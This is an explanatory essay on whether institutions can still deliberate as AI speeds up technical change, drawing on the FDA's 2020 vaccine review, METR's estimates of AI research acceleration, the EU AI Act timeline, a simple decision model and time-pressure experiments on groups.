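# Can institutions deliberate when AI shortens the time from decision to consequence?

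## What does deliberation need time for, and how could AI take that time away?

Deliberation is collective decision-making in which people exchange reasons and evidence, and can object and propose amendments, before a vote or ruling. Legislatures deliberate over bills, courts over cases, and standards committees (expert groups that write technical rules for industry) over questions such as how to test a product for safety. Their procedures take from weeks to years.

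Whether an institution has time to deliberate depends on the decision-to-consequence interval, which is the time between a decision, or a failure to decide, and effects that are hard to undo. Suppose a parliament needs two years to write safety rules for a new kind of chemical plant. If a plant takes five years to build, the parliament has time to deliberate, and probably to fix the rules once if they are wrong. But if a plant takes six months, the first ones will be running before the rules exist. AI systems that do scientific and engineering work could shorten the interval in many fields at once.

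A decision-making body is under time pressure when it has less time than its normal procedure takes. A deadline can cause this, and so can a crowded agenda. A committee with forty urgent files is short of time even without a fixed deadline.

### What the delay is for

Institutional delay consists of several steps that serve to find errors, hear the people affected, build consent and leave a record that others can review. Notice tells people that a decision is coming, so that those it will affect can attend. Gathering evidence gives the body a chance to catch mistakes, including those in the proposer's own material. Hearings bring in people who know things the members don't. They also let the eventual losers make their case, which is a large part of why losers go along with the result. Amendment allows objections to change the text, and without that possibility a hearing is mostly for show.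 The vote or ruling establishes who decided what and on which grounds. An appeal lets someone else correct the decision, but the reviewer needs a record of all the earlier steps.

Some delays serve none of these purposes and result only from scheduling. The US drug regulator's review of the first Covid vaccine is a less clear example of this than it first appears.

On 20 November 2020, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that its outside vaccine advisers would meet on 10 December to discuss the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The companies wanted an emergency use authorization, which allows an unapproved product to be used in an emergency. The FDA normally has to give at least 15 days' public notice of advisory meetings in the Federal Register. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that this rule was "possibly" why the meeting came almost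 a month after the trial results.

The dates don't support that. The formal notice, FDA's *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2020), appeared on 27 November, 13 days before the meeting, so the agency had waived its own rule. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, allows an exception in an emergency and requires the agency to explain a late notice. The agency cited the pandemic and the recent application. It said in its *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2020) that staff needed the 20-day gap to evaluate the data. Even with the shortened notice, the public could submit written comments, which went to the committee if they arrived by 4 December, and could apply until 2 December for a share of one hour of speaking time.

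The notice rule did not cause the delay, because the meeting itself was optional. Dyer reported in *White House demands to know how UK approved vaccine before FDA* (2020) that FDA rules require such a meeting before full approval but not before an emergency authorization. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, wanted reviewers to work through the raw trial data, and suggested that a hasty authorization could damage trust in a country where many people were already wary of vaccines. The agency was using the time to find errors and build consent, while Covid killed over 2,000 Americans a day. Britain's regulator, which had analysed the data as it came in, had already authorized the vaccine. It is hard to say how much harm the wait did. The first American deliveries were due on 15 December, and Dyer judged production to be the real bottleneck, but the delivery schedule may have been based on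 the meeting date.

### Who should be fast

Defending the proposed US constitution in *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued for giving executive power to one person, who can act with "activity, secrecy, dispatch", and leaving deliberation to a large legislature, where "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". He conceded that party quarrels in a legislature sometimes block good plans, but argued that they also make members consider decisions more carefully and check a majority's excesses.

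Hamilton thought an executive could act quickly and still be accountable, meaning obliged to give reasons for a decision to someone who can review, reverse or punish it. He argued that members of an executive council blame one another until the public cannot tell whom to censure, whereas a single executive cannot shift the blame. That seems right, but censure and punishment come after the decision, so the argument works best where the public has time to notice a mistake and remove the person responsible before the damage is permanent. The public loses that time when consequences quickly follow a decision.

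The political theorist William Scheuerman thinks that social and economic acceleration upsets Hamilton's division of labour. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), he argued that executives stand to gain the most from acceleration if they are the part of government best equipped to act fast and if economic and technical change keeps creating problems that call for fast action. Legislatures can hurry too, but they risk giving up the unhurried debate that earned them their standing. A leader who gains power from emergencies also has a reason to exaggerate or manufacture them.

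In *Social Acceleration* (2011), the sociologist Hartmut Rosa describes a high-speed society whose parts no longer change at the same pace. He distinguishes faster technology from faster social change (people switch occupations within one lifetime, whereas their ancestors kept a trade for generations) and from a faster pace of daily life. In Zantvoort's summary, Rosa holds that technology, the economy and society now change too fast for deliberative democracy to control them. In the research proposal *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, Van Kersbergen argues that democracies must therefore either bypass their own procedures or keep them and solve problems badly or late. Van Kersbergen adds that this dilemma also arises well outside crises. Generative AI, for instance, strains existing rules even though it isn't an emergency in the usual sense.

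It is unclear how much of this is happening. Scheuerman wrote that only systematic empirical research could show whether acceleration strengthens executive power, and van Kersbergen finds the literature, including Scheuerman's work, too speculative to have inspired solid research. Scheuerman also had doubts about the contrast between fast executives and slow legislatures. A modern executive is made up of many competing offices and can take a long time to do simple things. Legislators no longer spend weeks on the road or wait months for news, so some of the slowness of deliberation may be a holdover from when they did.

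### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse extend this older argument to AI. They expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to drive a hundred years of technological progress in under ten, because AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort. To show what that would be like, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 standoff over Soviet nuclear weapons, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different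 and far riskier.

The argument depends on events speeding up while human thinking does not. If everything ran ten times faster, including the president's thinking, the advisers' quarrels and the Soviet replies, the same events would simply happen sooner. Compressing the missile crisis from 13 days to 31 hours is alarming only because we imagine the people involved still thinking at their ordinary rate. So MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine a version in which technology changes as much as it really did over the century, but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of an ordinary waking day. Thirteen such days would leave about 22 waking hours for the missile crisis, roughly what 31 hours leave once people have slept.

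The harm comes from AI speeding up technical change while deliberation stays slow. People cannot learn or talk things over ten times faster, and terms of office and legislative calendars stay the same unless somebody changes them. If technical change ran ten times faster, a bill that takes eighteen months to pass would span fifteen years of change at the old rate. Trial and error would also suffer, because an institution has to see and understand the results of one attempt before it can improve the next.

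This thought experiment is not evidence, and it overlooks that faster invention doesn't obviously make a crisis shorter. Ships carrying missiles would still need days to cross an ocean. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect uneven progress, faster in mathematics and computer science than in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. A general claim about the speed of AI therefore doesn't settle how much time a particular committee has, since the time available could shrink to a fraction for a software regulator and hardly change for a drug regulator.

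### Why not leave the hard decisions to later AI?

One way to handle a rush caused by AI would be to wait for AI systems far wiser than people, make sure they are aligned (that they pursue the goals people intend), and leave the remaining problems to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this fails as a general policy, but they accept it for some problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it much better.

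Some problems arise before the AI that could handle them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and that group would then own the wiser system that came later. Other choices can be made only for a limited time. Governments are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and such norms can stay in place for decades. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. New treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and the people in charge at the critical moment will have been elected or appointed earlier. Even when AI can give good advice, procurement and privacy rules may keep it from reaching officials, or officials may distrust it and listen only to the parts they like, as they do with human experts.

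Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources that advanced AI brings to a 20 percent chance of having all of it. Both would then sign an agreement to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has any reason to sign, however wise its advisers are.

These reasons are not equally strong. The points about seizures of power and lost bargains hold no matter how good later AI is. The point about slow negotiations is weaker because it depends on people continuing to negotiate at their present pace, and MacAskill and Moorhouse elsewhere imagine AI diplomats brokering deals that humans could not reach. They also see a case for deliberately postponing some problems. For example, an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now would leave time to think about who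 should own what is out there.

### Three ways to fail

An institution that runs short of time can decide badly because it skipped the steps that would have caught the error. It can decide too late, after the effects have become hard to undo. Or it can lose the decision to another body that can act, such as an executive or a company.

Over the same few weeks of 2020, critics accused the FDA of moving too fast, moving too slowly, and possibly holding a hearing for show. Doshi and Herder's *Did the FDA Understaff Its Review of the Pfizer/BioNTech Vaccine?* (2020) objected that the agency had apparently assigned one clinical reviewer and one statistical reviewer to do in three weeks what usually takes months. In The Dispatch's *FDA Career Staff Are Delaying the Vaccine As Thousands of Americans Die*, a Johns Hopkins scientist argued that the review was too slow and that about 27,000 Americans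 would die while the application sat idle, though earlier doses would have prevented only some of those deaths. In *Hearing Without Listening*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, the patient advocate Kim Witczak said the rushed hearing might have been "a dog and pony show for the public", which would mean the decision was really made elsewhere.

Accountability differs in each case. A bad decision has an author and a record, so a court or a later parliament can reverse it if its effects can still be undone. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for a late decision, because while the damage accumulates there may be no ruling to appeal, and every member can say the matter was still under discussion. When the decision has moved elsewhere, the body that owes the public its reasons no longer decides, and the new decision-maker may not owe reasons to anyone. This can be hard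 to notice because the old body may keep meeting.

Most remedies accept a little more of one failure to get less of another, or try to do the deliberating early. Precommitment means deciding now what to do if a stated condition, the trigger, arises later. A contingency plan does this by naming the trigger, the action and who carries it out. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an AI model reaches a stated capability, specified safeguards must be in place or work must stop. Fast-track legislation takes a bill through its stages much faster than normal, and so risks a bad law to avoid a late one. An emergency power gives somebody legal authority to act at once in a crisis, without the usual consent or consultation. The legislature deliberately hands over the decision, and one way to get it back is a sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date unless the legislature renews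 it.

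## How much has AI shortened the interval so far?

AI can reduce the time an institution has to deliberate in three ways. Models may improve so quickly that a rule is outdated by the time it takes effect. People may use a new capability to cause harm sooner than they used to. AI can also give an institution so much more to read that it has less time for each document, even if none is more urgent than before. There are figures from autumn 2026 for all three, but much of the best evidence on how fast models are improving is secret.

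### Faster progress in the models

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff inside Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

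The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Across all developers, scores have risen only 1.4 times as fast. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to the research explains perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but calls that guess substantially uncertain.

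METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders must take the main conclusion largely on trust because they can't see evidence such as METR's estimates of algorithmic progress or its findings about bottlenecks. The public data also allow a milder reading. The forum user dprkay redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that it fits a single jump around the arrival of Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the old rate. The difference matters to a legislature because only the faster rate would continue.

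Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers must work roughly 10 times as fast to double the rate of AI progress. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.) Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work k² times as fast to make algorithms improve k times as fast. Cotra allows for k between 2 and 3, which gives a factor of 4 to 9, then settles on roughly 10 because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally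 put their own speed-up at about 12.

That estimate is very rough. If it is anywhere near right, half of MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment has come true in one company, because the people building its models get ten days' work done in a day while the people writing rules for them still get one day's work done.

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's original data it doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of models released in 2024 and 2025, found a doubling every three and a half months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's plot before November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,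 2026) updated the plot with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse where success depends on judgment. For instance, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful.

### What a doubling time means for a law

If a law takes L months to make and the time horizon doubles every D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the law exists.

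The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021. National governments agreed on their position in December 2022 and the European Parliament on its own in June 2023. The two sides reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the long-run figure for most of that period, it doubled 5.6 times in those 39 months. That is a factor of about 48, enough to go from ten-minute tasks to eight-hour ones. If a similar law were proposed today and took as long, and the horizon doubled every four months, it would double almost ten times, going from ten minutes to about three and a half weeks of full-time work. These figures leave out some of the wait, since most of the Act's duties were due to start a year or more after August 2024 and the technical standards behind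 some of them are late.

The estimate of the doubling time is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is harder to say how much progress a doubling represents, because the amount varies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 software tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

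The ratio doesn't measure how much of a law goes out of date either. A threshold set in computing power might be outdated within two doublings, but a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine still makes sense after any number of them. The ratio also counts all 39 months as lost time, but the negotiators used some of that time to add rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The Commission's draft had no separate rules for such models, and ChatGPT came out nineteen months after it. If the EU had passed the draft within a year, the law would probably have lacked those rules.

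The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed in the meantime. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), makes both complaints about Europe's efforts. It objects that rules which take years cannot keep up with technology that changes in months, and that the EU may have locked itself in too soon with an Act that will be difficult to amend. Both complaints can be true of the same law, so a shorter L would not obviously have helped.

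### Faster consequences

In computer security, attackers now put more capable AI models to use quickly. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first sixteen days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. The daily rate rose from at most six or seven reports to about 52. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has a firm count, and a single breach at a shared supplier can produce many reports.

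The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, though it did not think the methods were new. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen. But good practice includes fixing known flaws promptly, and an organisation that installs fixes once a month has based its schedule on how long attackers used to take.

How long a government has before a dangerous AI ability becomes available to everyone depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it once thousands of people have copied it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In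 October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka's figure relies on test scores, and developers can tune a model to do well on tests, so the practical gap may be wider. Even so, a government that wants to act before a new hacking ability becomes freely available has around half a year from the first public release, a sixth of the time the AI Act took.

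### More to read

Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv before journals have reviewed them, and moderators check the submissions. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In its October 2026 announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv complained of more "thin papers of narrow scope". Unless moderators now spend more hours in total, each paper gets about half the attention it did two years ago. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, a record at the time, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

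A cap like this restrains the most prolific authors but doesn't address growth in the number of people who each submit one or two papers. Other bodies have less freedom to ration. A court can't easily limit a citizen to two lawsuits a month, and an agency that has to consider public comments can't ignore the ten-thousandth because a machine helped write it. But the arXiv figures don't prove that courts or agencies face the same increase in submissions.

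### When the clock starts

An institution can't deliberate about a new AI capability until it knows the capability exists. AI companies use their strongest models internally before they release them. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Suppose a new capability takes twelve months to cause effects that are hard to undo, and the company keeps it secret for the first five. The legislature then has seven months to deliberate. Staff at the two companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, the public might learn of those models only through what the companies did with them.

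The speed-up at Anthropic is an example of the lag. It began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate in November 2026. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because a trend takes months to show. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The evidence against that argument came from models Anthropic had not released. Also in November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

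OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) accepts that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the laboratories. The companies still decide most of what they disclose, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. A parliament can hardly hold a company to account for a decision it doesn't know about.

Good forecasts could give institutions back some of the lost time. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at prediction, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by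 the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32 percent by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and they reached 94 percent by September.

In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

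Errors of this kind reduce an institution's lead time. A parliament that expects a capability in two years can start an eighteen-month bill with six months to spare, but the bill will be six months late if the capability arrives after one year. Company leaders were only slightly off, but a legislature has good reason to discount their predictions because they profit from high expectations.

### The case that consequences remain slow

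Models could be improving as fast as METR thinks while most of society has as much time as before. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building products with it, and adoption, when people change how they work. They expect the large effects of AI to take decades because adoption can go no faster than people and organisations change. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the buildings and the work.

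Narayanan and Kapoor see further reasons for slow adoption in high-stakes fields. Tools for predicting who will reoffend, or which children are at risk, still mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old. One product for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and such failures make buyers and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also give little weight to the number of users. By August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If they are right, the time horizon is the wrong measure for a legislature to watch. The legislature would have years to see how people use the technology, and should spend them making society more resilient while avoiding drastic rules based on guesses.

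Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Even OpenAI, which has the motive and skill to adopt its own products, gets uneven results from them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of research tasks that would take two to four hours, and fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with what METR's benchmark would imply for the same models. At an 80 percent success rate, the implied task length was 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. The comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published similar detail and may be further along, but it suggests that tidy test tasks overstate what the models can do. Kapoor, whom Newsroom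 America quotes on METR's update, was not surprised that the models fall short on open-ended work.

The spread of AI is harder to square with the essay. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, although they put adoption below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. By September, OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that many of these people use AI only occasionally and for minor tasks, such as finding a recipe. Revenue is harder to dismiss, since people don't usually pay much for something they rarely use. Frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the annual rate in early 2026 at eightfold. But companies can spend money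 on AI long before they reorganise anything around it, and they may drop some of the uses they are now trying.

The essay's argument also works best for adopters who have something to lose. A hospital has to worry about a tool that gets one case in ten wrong, but an attacker can use one that fails nine times in ten, because trying again costs almost nothing and needs no approval from a board or a regulator. Someone who posts a machine-written paper doesn't have to reorganise anything either, and moderators have to do the extra work. Institutions aren't protected by their own slow adoption here, because other people's adoption affects them. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy, resilience, is still worth paying for if good security practice stops nearly all the attacks.

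### Which decisions have less time

The interval has shrunk most clearly where people can use a new capability without anyone's permission. This affects rules on computer security and decisions about whether companies may publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking. It also affects the replacement of weak cryptography, now that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced that their models found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Oversight of AI research is probably the worst case, because the research is speeding up and outsiders hear about it late.

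In other areas, a slow step still separates an AI capability from its effects. Drug trials still have to wait for patients to get better or worse, and a power station takes years to build however quickly it is designed. Where the law forbids a product until a regulator approves it, the product can't lawfully reach the people it might harm during the review. Delay can still lead to deaths, as critics of the FDA said in 2020, but AI shortens the time for deliberation only if it makes waiting more harmful, for example by producing many more drugs worth approving. A court hearing a contract dispute or a parliament reforming pensions also has about as long as it ever had, unless AI-written filings crowd its agenda.

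It is harder to tell how much AI has shortened the interval for employment. Judging by the revenue figures, companies appear to be buying AI very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect them to reorganise slowly. A parliament that takes up a law on layoffs this year could therefore be years early or already late.

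## What does a group lose when it has less time to reason?

A body that decides early avoids the harm of further delay but is more likely to be wrong. Sometimes that risk is worth taking. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, a method for deciding after each new piece of evidence whether to stop or gather more. A much simpler model, with made-up numbers, illustrates the same tradeoff.

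### When haste is rational

Suppose a committee has to choose between two options, only one of which is right. If it decides at once, it has an even chance of being wrong. After t days of deliberation, its chance of being wrong is ½e^(−kt), where k is how fast it learns. If k is 0.1, each day removes about a tenth of the remaining chance of error. If a wrong choice causes a loss of L and each day of delay causes a loss of c, the expected total loss is ½Le^(−kt) + ct.

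Deliberating longer is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss from error faster than it increases the loss from delay. The best time to decide is t* = ln(kL/2c)/k, when the two rates are equal. If kL is no more than 2c, any delay does more harm than good, so it is best to decide immediately.

Suppose a wrong choice causes a loss of 100, each day of delay causes a loss of 1, and k is 0.1. The committee should deliberate for about 16 days. Its chance of error is then 10 percent, and its expected loss is about 26, with 10 from possible error and 16 from delay. If consequences arrive faster and each day of delay causes a loss of 5, the first day of deliberation would lower the chance of error from 50 to about 45 percent. That would reduce the expected loss from error by slightly less than the 5 added by the delay, so the committee should toss its coin immediately, with an expected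 loss of 50. If it could learn twice as fast, with k at 0.2, it should deliberate for about three and a half days, and its expected loss would be about 42.

So a committee that rushes isn't necessarily making a mistake. It is still much worse off, because the expected loss from its best option is almost twice what it was before, and learning twice as fast would remove only about a third of the increase. A needless deadline is different because it raises the expected loss without benefiting anyone. If each day of delay adds only 1 to the loss, forcing the committee to decide after five days raises its expected loss from 26 to 35.

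The model leaves out the consent that hearings help to build, and few people would accept a law chosen by coin toss. It also assumes that learning starts on the first day. If a committee spends its first week waiting for evidence, deciding at once or taking several weeks may be better than stopping after five days.

### Mistakes that a later decision can fix

If a parliament can repeal a bad rule before it does much harm, the loss from a wrong choice might be 20 instead of 100. With k at 0.1 and each day of delay adding a loss of 1, the parliament should then act at once, for an expected loss of 10. If the mistake is permanent and the loss is 1,000, the parliament should deliberate for 39 days.

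Waiting also has a value of its own when a step is irreversible. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued this about the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the argument with a forest that its owner can clear for farming. The owner can clear the forest later but can't bring it back once it is cleared. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits learns whether the forest is valuable, then either keeps it (320) or clears it (140). At even odds, waiting is worth 230 on average, compared with 190 for a promise never to clear. The OECD calculates that waiting is also worth more than clearing the forest at once.

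Delay has this value only if the owner can learn something from it, and waiting can also do lasting damage, as it may with climate change. There are few measurements of how much the effect matters. The OECD reports that for forests in Costa Rica, it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued another year to learn at more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the clean-up.

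A government deciding whether a company may publish an AI model's weights is in much the same position as the forest owner, since it can allow publication later but can't undo it. Waiting is worth more if tests can reveal something in the meantime, and less if another developer will soon publish an equivalent model.

### When a plan beats a fresh decision

A body with a contingency plan can act on the first day. If the plan has a chance q of being wrong for the case that arises, following it has an expected loss of qL. Following the plan is better when qL is less than the expected loss from deliberating after the case arises. In the first example, where each day of delay adds a loss of 1, the plan has to be wrong less than 26 percent of the time. If each day adds a loss of 5, the plan only has to be wrong less than half the time. So when consequences arrive faster, a less reliable plan can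 still be worth following, at least if the body has already done the planning.

A plan can save time even if it isn't good enough to follow blindly. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan is wrong 30 percent of the time and each day of delay adds 1 to the loss. Following the plan has an expected loss of 30, which is worse than deliberating from scratch. Starting from the plan and deliberating for eleven days reduces the committee's expected loss to 21. This assumes that the members really reconsider the plan, which may be optimistic because people tend to hold on to their first view.

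### What hurried groups talk about

In the model, the speed of learning is fixed. Losing time does more harm than the formula implies if people reason worse when they feel rushed, and extra time may help very little if they never share what they know.

The psychologists Karau and Kelly (2004), in *Time Pressure and Team Performance*, review research on time limits in groups and set out their Attentional Focus Model. They think time pressure makes a group concentrate on whatever seems most central to its task. Some pressure helps, because members chat less and drop irrelevant points, but under greater pressure they also start to drop points that matter. Their 1992 experiment, which varied how much time groups had for a task, fits this account. Groups performed best under moderate pressure and socialized less as time became scarcer.

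Concentrating on what looks central is dangerous when the decisive facts are scattered, each known to only one member. Psychologists call this pattern of information a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985) pointed out that members with partial, lopsided information may start with preferences they wouldn't have if they knew everything, and that these preferences may then bias what they discuss.

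In *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, Bowman (2002) tested how time pressure affects such groups, using 354 Michigan State University students in 118 groups of three. Each group chose between two imaginary cholesterol drugs. Drug B was better overall, with 12 good points and 9 bad ones, while drug A had 9 good and 12 bad. Every member received the same six good points about A and six bad points about B, but each remaining good or bad point went to only one member. Of 49 students who read all the facts, 82 percent preferred B, compared with only 13 percent of group members before they talked.

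Bowman gave half the groups a stopwatch and told them that the fastest ones with the right answer would enter a draw for a cash prize. The other groups only had to be right to enter. Hurried groups talked for under four minutes on average, and the others for almost twelve. Sixteen of the 60 hurried groups (27 percent) chose B, compared with 26 of the 58 unhurried ones (45 percent). Bowman also varied what members could look at while they talked, and the shares choosing B were as follows.

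| What members could use | Hurried groups | Unhurried groups |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 19% | 20% |
| Their own fact sheets | 23% | 45% |
| Fact sheets with the facts only they had underlined | 43% | 71% |

Extra time barely helped groups that relied on memory. Hurried groups with underlined sheets did about as well as unhurried groups with plain ones, so good preparation might make up for some lost time. But only 14 groups at each level of time pressure had underlined sheets, and Bowman found no reliable evidence that the effect of time pressure differed between these types of groups.

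Hurried groups said they had spent more of the discussion on facts everyone already knew. *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (Bowman and Wittenbaum, 2012), the later journal article on the experiment, reports that groups with fact sheets favoured the facts that only one member had, and that this preference was stronger without time pressure.

The overall effect of time pressure is not very secure. If one more unhurried group had chosen the wrong drug, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Bowman had also predicted the opposite result. In a similar experiment in 1999, Kelly and Karau found that pressure tended to help groups whose members began strongly in favour of the wrong drug. Bowman's explanation is that those groups felt little real pressure, and may have thought harder because they imagined reporting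 to the company's president. *Group interaction and group decision-making*, a dissertation that used a similar drug task, found that pressure hurt decisions only when members started with a strong preference for the wrong drug. Kelly and Karau had seen signs of a benefit under that same condition.

The Attentional Focus Model can explain either result afterwards because it doesn't predict which facts a rushed group will find important. The benefit of marking facts that only one member knows is easier to believe, because it appeared in both Bowman's experiment and the dissertation.

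Time alone may not help people who have already made up their minds. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each person part of the information, then had them read a record of a discussion that included every fact. People still hardly ever solved the hidden profile, a task in which the best choice becomes clear only when all the facts are combined. They judged the new facts in light of the preference they had already formed. A hearing that brings out all the evidence can therefore fail if members settled on a view beforehand.

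### Pressure to agree

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski attributes many effects of time pressure to the need for closure, a desire for a definite answer to a question. *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) divides this desire into wanting an answer soon and then wanting to keep it. Noise, tiredness and alcohol can also increase this desire.

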